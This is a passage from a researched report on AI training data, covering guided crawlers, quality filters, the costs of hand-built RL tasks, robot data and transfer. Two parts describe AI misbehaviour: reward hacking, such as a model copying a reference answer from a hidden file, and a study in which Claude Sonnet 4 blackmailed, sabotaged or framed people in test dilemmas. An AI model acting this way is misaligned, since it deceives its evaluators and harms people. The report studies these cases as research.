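With five pages and ρ = 0.5, this is 2.5/3, or 0.83. One page gives 0.5 and three give 0.75, so the first few pages add the most information. Ostendorff also directly measured how well a sample predicts the share of good pages among a host's remaining pages. The rank correlation was 0.53 with three pages and 0.57 with five, so the prediction is useful but rough.

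He then simulated a crawler that samples three pages from every host, then fetches every page from the hosts with the best samples. On a small budget, it collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as a crawler that went equally deep on every host. On larger budgets, the ratio fell to 1.7. Fetching hosts in order of centrality did little better than treating them all alike.

A guided crawl's advantage over an undirected one has to shrink as both cover more of the web, because two crawlers that fetch everything end up with the same pages. Guidance helps most when a developer can fetch only a small part of the web or wants to refresh a corpus quickly. It helps less at a company such as Microsoft, which already has a crawl of about 1.2 trillion pages, although guidance could still spare website owners some traffic.

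Common Crawl's allocation is barely related to quality. One crawl left an estimated 58 million good pages unfetched, and Ostendorff found that each of six crawls from 2021 to 2024 missed tens of millions. Of the 58 million, 62 percent were on 6.5 percent of hosts. News publishers and scholarly repositories were prominent among the sites he could categorize. A developer may not be able to collect all these pages, since some publishers restrict crawlers.

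At roughly 1,000 tokens per page, 58 million pages would hold 58 billion tokens. Ostendorff gives 6 trillion tokens as an illustrative total for Common Crawl's hundred-odd crawls, before removing duplicates. That total is a sixth the size of Qwen3's training set, so the pages are worth having. But they probably already count toward Epoch AI's estimate of how much text the web holds, so fetching them would give developers access to more of that text without adding to the total.

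### How far to trust the quality score

Both text crawlers depend on a classifier to predict which pages are good. Ostendorff's main simulation also measures the crawler's success with the same kind of score, and he trained no model on the pages. Yu and colleagues' evidence is stronger here because they trained models, though their oracle relies on the same classifier as their crawler. Neither study ran on the live web, where a crawler must wait for slow servers, limit its requests to each site and find hosts that no stored collection includes.

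A classifier of this type learns to tell a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) show in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that an ideal classifier scores a page r/(1 + r), where r is the frequency of that kind of page in the trusted set divided by its frequency on the web. A kind of page that makes up 3 in 10,000 trusted documents and 1 in 10,000 web pages therefore scores 0.75. Another kind, which makes up 100 in 10,000 of each, scores only 0.5, even though it is far more common in the trusted set.

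A page therefore scores higher for being unlike the ordinary web as well as for resembling the trusted documents. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on text filtered with increasing strictness. Stricter filtering generally made the models better at answering science questions, but with most of the trusted sets it eventually made them worse at predicting the trusted documents themselves. The filter helped mainly by removing bad pages. A crawler can use it for that purpose, but this is weak evidence that the crawler has found the best text on the web.

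Classifiers also differ in which pages they rate as good. Ostendorff found a correlation of −0.46 between the scores of DCLM and Nemotron-CC's quality classifier, another widely used filter, across 462,494 pages in many languages. This is partly because the two filters treat English and non-English pages in opposite ways. Two crawlers that followed these filters across the whole web could collect very different pages.

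People may not share a filter's judgment either. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students rate 100 pages for educational value, using the same instructions a language model had followed to label the training data for FineWeb-Edu's filter. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers had picked the pages whose scores changed most after reformatting, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages.

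A mistaken filter does more harm in a crawler than in later processing. A developer who has kept the raw crawl can filter it again, but it won't include pages that the crawler skipped. This matters most for languages and subjects that the classifier scores badly. Ostendorff suggests reserving part of the budget for wider exploration, much as Internet Explorer uses a tenth of its searches for low-ranked concepts.

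There is some evidence that training on a broad range of sites improves models. *Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) divided hosts by how often they lie on the shortest paths between other hosts. Central hosts included Wikipedia and YouTube, while peripheral ones included a dance-film company and a personal writing site. Models with 1.4 billion parameters improved on symbolic reasoning when trained on central hosts, and on science and common sense when trained on peripheral ones. An equal mix of the two averaged 41.4 percent over 23 tasks, compared with 39.8 percent for random sampling. Combining the centrality scores with DCLM's classifier raised the average to 43.8 percent. The study selected from pages that a crawler had already fetched, but a crawler that ranks every page on one scale could easily neglect either central or peripheral hosts.

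### A fixed filter or the current model's gaps

Craw4LLM uses no input from the model that will train on its pages. Like Ostendorff's sampling method, it is therefore still passive collection, with the quality filter moved to an earlier stage. The results of both methods are evidence for crawling more efficiently, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can direct its own data collection.

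Internet Explorer comes closer, since its scores depend on how the current model represents each picture and change as the model trains. But a picture scores well if it resembles the target set, even if the model already handles such pictures correctly. Li and colleagues argue that similar pictures give the training method harder distinctions to learn. Similarity is a reasonable proxy for learning potential, but it doesn't identify what the model has yet to learn. If the model keeps confusing two breeds of terrier, the score doesn't direct the search toward terriers instead of the retrievers that the model already recognizes.

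The target set also makes the problem easier, because a user with a few thousand photographs of pets has already shown the system what to look for. For a general assistant, developers would have to supply something comparable, perhaps a collection of its recent failures, and update it as the assistant improves.

The missing experiment would give two crawlers the same starting addresses and the same number of fetches, counting every page they visit. One would follow a fixed quality filter, and the other would follow a score based on the current model's errors. Researchers would then train identical models on the two collections and repeat the runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. The second crawler would need fresh scores as the model learned. That is practical for a small image model that finishes all its rounds in 40 hours, but scoring billions of pages after every round for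 a large language model would take far more computation. A developer could reduce the computation by updating the score only between stages of training, such as before midtraining, when Olmo 3's developers were already testing which new data would help.

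## What hand-built data costs and what limits its growth

Even a guided crawler can only fetch published pages, so developers still pay people to build tasks for skills such as repairing a failing server or closing a company's monthly accounts. How far this can scale depends on the price of a task, how many tasks a model needs, how long each one stays useful, and whether builders can maintain quality when they hire thousands of people.

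### What developers pay

Suppliers rarely publish prices, so most figures come from interviews. Barber and Denain cover what leading labs were paying around the start of 2026, as does SemiAnalysis. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gives prices that industry insiders quoted in November.

| What the developer buys | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
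| Working copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One record of a user's actions (China) | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) |
| One complete record of a piece of office work (China) | about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) |

The Chinese records show what a person did in an application and may not include a grader, so they aren't exactly equivalent to tasks. The price for a copy of Slack, a workplace chat program, comes from a single interviewee.

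The cost of copying an application is spread over all the tasks that use the copy. A $20,000 copy of a website adds $100 to the cost of each task if 200 tasks use it. A $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,500 per task for 200 tasks, or $300 per task for 1,000. Copies also last longer than tasks. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies as one-time purchases and reuses them for later models. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million.

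Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. A supplier would ask roughly that much if it otherwise expected to sell the same work to four or five laboratories. Some suppliers do resell their work. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes described standardized datasets that suppliers can offer to several buyers. Contracts often cost seven figures a quarter, although one researcher had seen them at $300,000 to $500,000. At $1,000 per task, a $400,000 contract buys 400 tasks.

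Labor makes up most of the price of hand-built data. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write training data, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *揭秘Mercor* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese profile of the company. One Mercor advertisement offered $70 to $80 an hour to lawyers with an advanced degree and at least two years of practice in China. At $75 an hour, two-thirds of the price of a $1,000 task would pay for about nine hours of work, including review.

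Some of the work Zhou describes could plausibly take nine hours. To make a troubleshooting task for APEX-SWE, a benchmark Mercor built with the coding company Cognition, an engineer writes 500 to 1,000 lines of normal server logs and mixes in 10 to 20 lines that show symptoms of a fault. The engineer also sets up chat records, monitoring tools, a container to run everything in and a reference repair.

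### How the bill compares with compute

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. The first figure is about 5 percent of the second, but it is an amount one company discussed spending, while the second is a projection for another company.

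Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, and Zhou reports that 91 percent of it, or about $560 million, came from model developers. Anthropic had $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses over the same six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Model developers' combined payments to Mercor therefore equaled about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses, though those expenses include the cost of serving customers.

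Mercor has large competitors, such as Surge AI, whose annual revenue SemiAnalysis believed was close to $1 billion. Chinese laboratories add to the demand. According to EconoTimes, Forbes estimated that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. That estimate covers every kind of labeling and came from two entrepreneurs who had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

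Spending on hand-built data is also rising quickly. Mercor's annualized revenue reached $2 billion in June 2026, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said it had doubled in four months (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). Compute budgets are much larger, though. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

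In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt (2025) suggested that a leading AI company might reasonably put 5% of its spending into RL environments, which could easily come to $1 billion.

| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion |
|---|---|
| $100, or about an hour of a software engineer's time | 10 million |
| $1,000 | 1 million |
| $10,000 | 100,000 |

Even the last row is about the size of Olmo 3's RL set, although most of Olmo 3's prompts were much simpler than a $10,000 task. A useful set for one kind of work can be far smaller. EconoTimes reports that Mercor trained Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,928 tasks, and that the model's pass rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16 to 27 percent. At the usual prices, those 1,928 tasks would cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million. The results come from Mercor itself, which sells such tasks.

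Greenblatt agrees with Mechanize that expensive tasks can be worth buying, but thinks Mechanize's essay overstates what laboratories would soon spend on an average task, perhaps tenfold or more. This is partly because many training tasks are short, and partly because the public price of a model's output can be three times what the compute costs the laboratory. For a hard software task, Greenblatt estimates $10 to $1,000 of compute per training run, plus whatever later runs use, compared with Mechanize's figure of $480 per run, or $2,400 over five runs.

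Greenblatt also doubts that laboratories can raise their spending on tasks as fast as their spending on compute. Companies already have an industrial process for buying more chips, but to build good environments they would have to hire and organize many people. Greenblatt therefore expects a laboratory to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on compute for RL. The 5 and 6 percent ratios above are roughly consistent with this estimate, but they don't confirm it because they also include compute used for other purposes.

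Mechanize forecast that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task for flagship models by about August 2026, which now looks too high for a typical task. Tasks usually cost up to $2,000 in early 2026, and the most elaborate Chinese records cost about $1,500 that November. Some tasks probably do cost what Mechanize predicted. If the usual prices are for work that a supplier can resell, exclusive rights to a $1,000 task would cost $4,000 to $5,000. Leading laboratories also keep their own contracts secret, so higher prices could go unreported. Greenblatt expected a few expensive tasks among many cheaper ones, which fits the published prices better.

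### The cost of replacing old tasks

Developers have to keep buying new tasks, because models improve until the old ones are too easy. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would drop a task once the model passes it 70 percent of the time. Another wanted a smooth range of difficulty, including some tasks the model can't yet do at all, so that new tasks become learnable as the model masters old ones.

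The odds of passing a task, meaning passes divided by failures, give a rough estimate of how long the task lasts. The odds are about 0.03 at a pass rate of 3 percent and 2.3 at 70 percent, so they rise about 75-fold over the task's life. A task lasts for about four models if each new model triples the odds, and about two if each multiplies them by ten. For a developer that releases several models a year, a task might last a year or less.

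The yearly bill is then

tasks in the stock × price per task × replacements per year.

The table shows what happens when one or more of these change. A replacement rate of 1 means the developer replaces the whole stock once a year.

| Case | Tasks | Price | Replacements per year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | $1,000 | 1 | $100 million |
| Tasks last two years | 100,000 | $1,000 | 0.5 | $50 million |
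| Tasks last three months | 100,000 | $1,000 | 4 | $400 million |
| Cheapest usual price | 100,000 | $200 | 1 | $20 million |
| Highest usual price | 100,000 | $2,000 | 1 | $200 million |
| Ten times as many tasks | 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 1 | $1 billion |
| Many costly, short-lived tasks | 1,000,000 | $2,000 | 2 | $4 billion |

Doubling any of the three terms doubles the cost, so the term with the widest plausible range matters most. That term is the number of tasks, which could differ by a factor of a thousand, from about 2,000 for one kind of work to millions for the whole economy. Replacement rates in the table differ by a factor of 8 and usual prices by a factor of 10. The number of tasks is also the hardest term to estimate, because it depends on how much a model trained on one kind of work learns about another.

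Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. If training on one occupation's tasks did not help a model with any other, and each occupation required 2,000 tasks, a developer would need 1.6 million tasks. At $1,000 per task, replacing them all every year would cost $1.6 billion a year. This would be expensive but affordable, at about 8 percent of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute.

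The terms can also rise together, because faster progress makes tasks stop being useful sooner, and harder replacements take more expert time. In the last row of the table, data would cost $4 billion, about a fifth of the projected $19 billion and no longer a minor expense.

### Finding experts and checking their work

A shortage of workers is not the obvious obstacle. A million tasks at nine hours each would take 9 million hours, or about 4,500 people working full time for a year. Zhou reports that in May 2026 Mercor was already paying more than $14 million a week to over 30,000 active contractors. A year of those payments would cover the labor in about 1.1 million tasks priced at $1,000 each, although the contractors also do other work.

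The same figures come to about $470 per contractor per week, or a little over six hours' work at $75 an hour. Zhou cautions that the size of Mercor's network doesn't measure how many people are working. Foody describes the network as more than five million experts getting paid to train models, but fewer than 1 percent were active in a typical week that spring.

Supervising the work is harder than finding people to do it. A founder told Barber and Denain that experts aren't that hard to find, "but managing them and doing quality control is hard". Another said only the difficulty of making enough good tasks kept the company's revenue from growing. Zhou explains that on some Mercor projects, one contractor writes the task and another approves it or sends it back for changes. A reviewer has to know the field about as well as the writer, so a company that doubles its writers needs about twice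 as many capable reviewers, and it may have to take them away from writing.

The most important check is for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. In a spreadsheet task, for example, a model might find the reference answer in a hidden file and copy it. Builders have to run a capable model on the task, read the successful attempts, fix any loopholes and repeat. One founder said this takes "many many iterations", and a later model may still find a loophole that earlier ones missed.

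Even well-known tasks have faults. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs, and that 82 of the 138 problems examined (59.4 percent) had substantial faults. Engineers had screened all 500 of the benchmark's problems before its release. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) write in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through the project's record of changes. They are seeking support for a team to audit environments, so they have a reason to emphasize the problem, but this fault is easy to verify.

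Faulty tasks raise the cost of sound ones. If a developer pays $1,000 per task and only one in three is sound, each sound task costs $3,000, plus the cost of identifying it. If nobody finds the faulty tasks, the developer also spends compute training the model to cheat.

Contractors may also secretly use a language model to write tasks that they sell as their own expert work. The laboratory then pays an expert's rate for text it could have generated itself, often covering material its own model has already learned. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that supervisors struggle to prevent this. Contractors who use a model openly can save time on routine parts of a task, such as filling a simulated inbox with messages.

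Long chains of subcontractors lower both the price paid per item and the quality of the work. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several firms until the price per item had fallen to between 1.5 and 3 yuan (20 to 45 cents). Workers labeled the first 5 percent carefully and padded out the rest. Those rates were too low to pay an expert to read each item, let alone write it.

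Buyers now test deliveries by training one model with a supplier's data and another without it, and they permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't improve the model. They can run this test only after the supplier has done the work, so a careful supplier finds it hard to prove beforehand that its tasks deserve a higher price than padded ones. If buyers spend more, they may therefore get more bad data as well as more good data.

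As models improve, fewer people can also write a useful task. Writing one that a strong model nearly always fails may take a specialist, and specialists cost more. Contractors told Forbes that Mercor paid some people $21 an hour on a project involving short videos for Meta, then offered $16 on another. Mercor disputes that reporting. Even the higher rate is less than a third of what the company advertised for Chinese lawyers.

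A task doesn't have to require rare knowledge to be difficult, though. A month of bookkeeping for a small company takes only steps that an ordinary accountant knows, yet a model can still lose track of an unpaid invoice halfway through. Experts should therefore run short first in fields such as mathematics, where problems are short and models are already nearly as good as the best people. In long office work, many more people can still find tasks that models do badly.

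### How the price could fall

Greenblatt points out that people would often build tasks in batches. Suppose an accountant and an engineer spend $5,000 on a simulated payroll system, including a program that changes the employees, tax rules and errors each time. If they get fifty useful tasks from it, each costs $100. The tasks will resemble one another, so a model will learn less from them than from fifty designed separately, but they can still be good value.

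Developers can also save the supplier's margin by hiring the experts themselves. Mercor keeps about a third of its revenue, so a laboratory with equally good management could get a $1,000 task for about $670. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI is building its own data team partly for this reason. Secrecy is another reason to hire directly. In March 2026, hackers took about four terabytes of data from Mercor. Lazarus reports that the data included records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta builds its RL pipelines.

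SemiAnalysis thinks that Anthropic buys from many young suppliers partly to make them compete, and that this attracts investors who help subsidize the costs. If so, some tasks may now sell for less than they cost to make, and prices could rise when the investors want profits.

The largest savings would come from having AI do more of the work. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. That excludes payments to contractors, so it doesn't mean that models write most of the tasks. Zhou reports that on Mercor's APEX benchmark, the company's automatic grading, which followed scoring guides written by experts, agreed with human reviewers 89 percent of the time. Reviewers can cover many more tasks if they check only doubtful cases, but someone still has to identify those cases.

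Greenblatt expected that AI would substantially help human builders before it could build good environments on its own, and that costs would gradually fall as a result. According to a less hopeful article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, making high-quality data demands "increasing sophistication and compute", and such data is the scarcest ingredient of AI training. The two views are compatible, because AI can make a task of a given difficulty cheaper each year while developers spend the savings on harder tasks, as they have done with computing power. The average price of a task could then stay at $1,000 for years while the tasks became more demanding.

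### Robots have no web to start from

Language model developers buy tasks to supplement trillions of tokens of published text. Robot developers have to pay for even basic examples because, as Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot*, they have no comparable public record of physical actions.

In teleoperation, one of the most common methods, a person uses controls to move a robot through a job, such as folding a shirt, while software records the camera images and the robot's joint positions. The model learns to predict the operator's next movement from the camera images, much as a language model predicts the next token. The recordings match what the robot can physically do, but each hour of recording occupies both a person and a robot. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings turn out to be useful for training.

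The cost of a usable hour is

(operator's hourly pay + robot's hourly cost) ÷ usable share.

If an operator earns $20 an hour, a $30,000 robot lasts for 3,000 hours, and a third of the recordings are good enough to keep, each usable hour costs ($20 + $10) ÷ 1/3, or $90, not counting supervisors, repairs or space. These figures are invented but modest. Raising the usable share to two-thirds would halve the cost, while a free robot would reduce it by only a third.

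At that price, a well-funded company can afford the largest collections. Davison reports in *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours in less than a year, which would come to about $9 million if all were usable. A few years earlier, the largest datasets in robot research held a few tens of hours. Open X-Embodiment, a project of 21 institutions, then combined recordings from 22 kinds of robot into about 2,000 hours. Another dataset, RH20T, covers about 150 tasks that depend on touch, such as plugging in a USB cable, and includes sound and force as well as pictures.

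These collections are still tiny compared with a text corpus. Reading Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens aloud at 150 words a minute would take about 3.2 billion hours, or 32,000 times as long as Scale AI's recordings. Recording that many hours at $90 an hour would cost nearly $290 billion. The comparison is rough, because an hour of video and joint movements contains much more raw data than an hour of speech.

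A cheaper substitute is to record people doing ordinary work with their own hands. Hao-Shu Fang, who led the work on RH20T, told Davison that people handle objects every day but nobody records it. Fang wants to build wearable devices that capture touch and movement as well as video. This would eliminate the cost of the robot and, if people wear the devices at their usual jobs, much of the cost of wages. Karl Pertsch, one of Open X-Embodiment's organizers, thinks human recordings are valuable but that developers will still need a lot of robot data for fine control. A video of someone threading a needle doesn't show how much current to send to a robot's finger.

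Pertsch expects robot data to become much cheaper once robots earn money while they record. A hotel-cleaning robot's earnings could cover the cost of its data, and a thousand such robots working eight hours a day would record almost 3 million hours a year. But most of those hours would show the same beds and bathrooms, so the developer would still have to pay people to demonstrate the tasks the robot does badly.

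## Does training on built tasks carry over to tasks nobody built?

The number of tasks people would have to build depends on transfer, meaning how much a model improves at tasks that weren't in its training data. If transfer is strong, a few thousand varied tasks might prepare a model for most office work, but if it is weak, every job needs its own set of tasks.

Suppose there are 1,000 occupations with 100 workflows each, such as issuing refunds or closing the monthly accounts, and that a model needs 50 tasks to learn a workflow. With no transfer, people would have to build

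1,000 × 100 × 50 = 5 million tasks.

If each task also teaches the model ten others, and no two tasks teach the same thing, the number falls to 5 million ÷ 11, or about 455,000. If what they teach overlaps at random, covering 90 percent of the work takes about a million tasks.

| Other tasks that each built task teaches | Tasks needed with no overlap | Tasks needed for 90% coverage with random overlap |
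|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000,000 | 4,500,000 |
| 10 | 455,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 114,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 11,500 |

At $1,000 per task, the cost in the middle column falls from $5 billion to $5 million as transfer improves. The inputs are invented, but transfer matters more than the price of a task, which usually varies by only a factor of ten.

### More environments, same amount of training

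In *RLVE*, the most direct test of whether variety helps, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments by hand. Each is a program that generates endless problems of one kind and checks the answers. The Sudoku environment, for example, hides cells in a completed grid and checks the model's answer against the rules, so the program never has to solve a puzzle itself. Other environments cover sorting, integration and programming contest problems.

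Each environment adjusts its difficulty to the model. Training starts at level 0, and when the model solves at least 90 percent of the problems at its current top level, the software adds a harder level. It also drops the easiest levels once the range gets too wide. The model eventually solved everything in a fixed, low range of difficulty and stopped learning, while most problems in a fixed, wide range were too easy or too hard to be useful.

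To measure transfer, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments and built a 2,500-problem test from them. They trained each of four models, with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters, on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the other environments. Each larger set included the smaller ones, and the training setup was otherwise identical. All four models did better on the unseen environments as the number of training environments grew. Since one environment can supply unlimited problems, the improvement came from the variety of environments rather than the number of problems.

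The researchers also trained on all 400 environments and tested on six outside benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic. They started with a model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 problems. Training on the environments for about 1,100 hours of processor time raised its average score by 3.37 points, while continuing on the original problems for 3,600 hours raised it by 0.49 points. Some of that advantage may come from using fresh problems. In a second test, both datasets were fresh, and training on the 400 environments still beat training on 103,000 difficult mathematics problems by about 2 points.

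*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found something similar with far fewer environments. A model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments did better on mathematics, which neither dataset targeted, than one trained on 25,000 real coding problems. The synthetic and real problems differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence that variety helps.

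These results are encouraging for building tasks by hand, because a few hundred generators improved skills they weren't built to teach. But Zeng and colleagues' unseen environments were a random sample of the same collection as the training environments, and all of them posed self-contained problems with checkable answers. A model can go from sorting numbers to Sudoku without learning new controls, but it would have to learn them to go from a spreadsheet to a hospital's booking system.

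### One environment at a time

Transfer was much weaker when the controls and rules changed. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained each model in one of five environments and tested it in all five. WebShop is a simulated store, SearchQA has models answer questions with a search engine, and TextCraft has them make items from Minecraft. ALFWorld simulates household chores, and BabyAI is a simple grid world. The table shows how many points a 7-billion-parameter model gained or lost in each environment, on a scale of 0 to 100.

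| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The model gained 41.5 points on average in the environment it trained on and 3.4 points in other environments, so about 8 percent of the improvement carried over. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the figure was just under 7 percent. Both models are small, and larger ones may transfer more.

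Some large effects don't show in the averages. Training on SearchQA helped with shopping because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. But training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list.

Transfer within an environment was far stronger. Training only on WebShop's easier tasks raised the same model's score on the harder ones by 60 points. In the calculation above, this kind of transfer would reduce the 50 tasks per workflow but not the 100,000 workflows. The reduction could be larger, because many workflows share software. An accountant and a sales manager may both use Excel, and practice with it for one job could help with the other.

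Even when transfer is weak, a developer can still train a model on each environment in turn. When Xi and colleagues took a model trained on WebShop and trained it on TextCraft, it learned TextCraft slightly better than a model that started with TextCraft, and its WebShop score barely changed. A model can therefore accumulate skills this way, but someone has to build an environment for each skill.

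### Which kinds of variety help

Builders who can build only some environments need to know which ones transfer best. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. In early experiments, scores on unseen environments fell as the score on the training environment rose, so the researchers looked for ways to limit this drop.

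The training environments that carried over better gave the model more information to sort through at each step and required longer plans. Realism mattered less than these two properties. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box around a grid, prepared the model better for a simulated science laboratory than ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld's household chores look much more like laboratory work.

With only four environments, a pattern like this could easily be a coincidence. Liu and colleagues therefore tested part of it directly by adding irrelevant details to what the model saw, without changing the tasks. This consistently improved performance in unseen environments. Having the model reason step by step during training also helped. For a company deciding whether to pay for a faithful copy of Slack, the results suggest that clutter, such as unrelated messages and channels, may matter more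 for transfer than an exact match to the original. A faithful copy could still be better for teaching Slack itself.

The number of tasks can also be misleading. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean three different things: recording more attempts at the same tasks, writing more tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with new rules. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes also varying the harness, the software through which the model acts. If a supplier delivers 10,000 tasks in one imitation spreadsheet, the model gets plenty of practice with only one set of rules and controls.

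One founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. A researcher they interviewed wanted tasks that share skills instead of unrelated ones.

### The analogy with GPT-3

The founders of Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, expect transfer to improve sharply once there are enough environments. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares RL today to language models before GPT-3, when developers had to fine-tune a model separately for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples, simply because it was larger and trained on a huge range of text. The founders think training on thousands of diverse environments will similarly produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

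Barnett and colleagues estimate the scale from DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem, these would take a person about six years of continuous work. Raising R1's RL compute a thousandfold, to roughly what leading developers used for pretraining, would require about 6,000 years of work, which they round up to 10,000. At eight hours per task, 10,000 years is 11 million tasks.

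That is more than twice the 5 million in the no-transfer case, so the plan makes sense only if tasks are cheap to produce. Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training", in which the model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The grader checks the new program's behavior against the original's. The web is full of software, so much of the variety in these tasks would come from passive collection, as it did for GPT-3.

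The estimate of 10,000 years is based on how much compute developers could use, not on a measurement of when transfer improves. Zeng and colleagues found gains in the direction Barnett and colleagues predict, but their experiments stop at 400 environments, and the gains were steady rather than sudden. Replication training would also cover only software. Barnett and colleagues concede that good tests take a lot of engineering, that exact copying is an unusual job, and that a model trained this way might still be poor at management.

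### Practice instead of learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew the opposite lesson from the growth of RL environments. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel observed that developers were paying to teach models particular programs, such as web browsers and Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argued that this advance training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AI that can do most human work isn't close.

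Patel's main example is a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to classify such images would be easy. Patel thinks this misses the point, because each laboratory prepares slides its own way and the biologist has many other small tasks that change from day to day. Building a training set for each task would cost more than it saved.

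One objection is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company. This is a good reply, but his concession limits what the purchases can prove, since a developer might train a model on Excel in advance even if the model could learn it on the job.

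Another objection is that narrow training only has to produce an AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn as people do. Patel found this "super implausible" in 2025, but largely accepts it in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), because AI has advanced so fast on well-defined mathematics problems and much of AI research has similarly measurable goals. Patel hasn't concluded that transfer is strong, however. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still holds that models lack basic learning abilities, and says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematics problems but can't do a video editor's job.

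### Teaching behavior instead of skills

Transfer also matters when developers train a model to behave well, because they can't write an example for every situation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did these things 22 percent of the time on average. The researchers trained it on several datasets that they had designed, most of them written by Claude.

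| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits. Training on the advice data carried over better, even though the model only gave advice in that data and never faced a dilemma itself. It worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth as many tokens, and produced the best overall result on an older version of the audit.

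The quality of the answers mattered as much as the choice of situation. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, so changing the situation alone was not enough. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the reasons for good behavior.

In a separate experiment, they added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied instructions to RL tasks about refusing harmful requests. With this variety, behavior in the dilemmas improved slightly faster, much as clutter helped Liu and colleagues' agents.

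These results don't show that an accountant's explanation of bookkeeping principles could replace thousands of practice tasks. Claude could presumably already refrain from blackmail and only needed to do so reliably, whereas a model that can't reconcile two sets of accounts has to learn how. Poor generalization also remains a problem for behavior. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change what it does only in narrow contexts.

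### Results that would move each side

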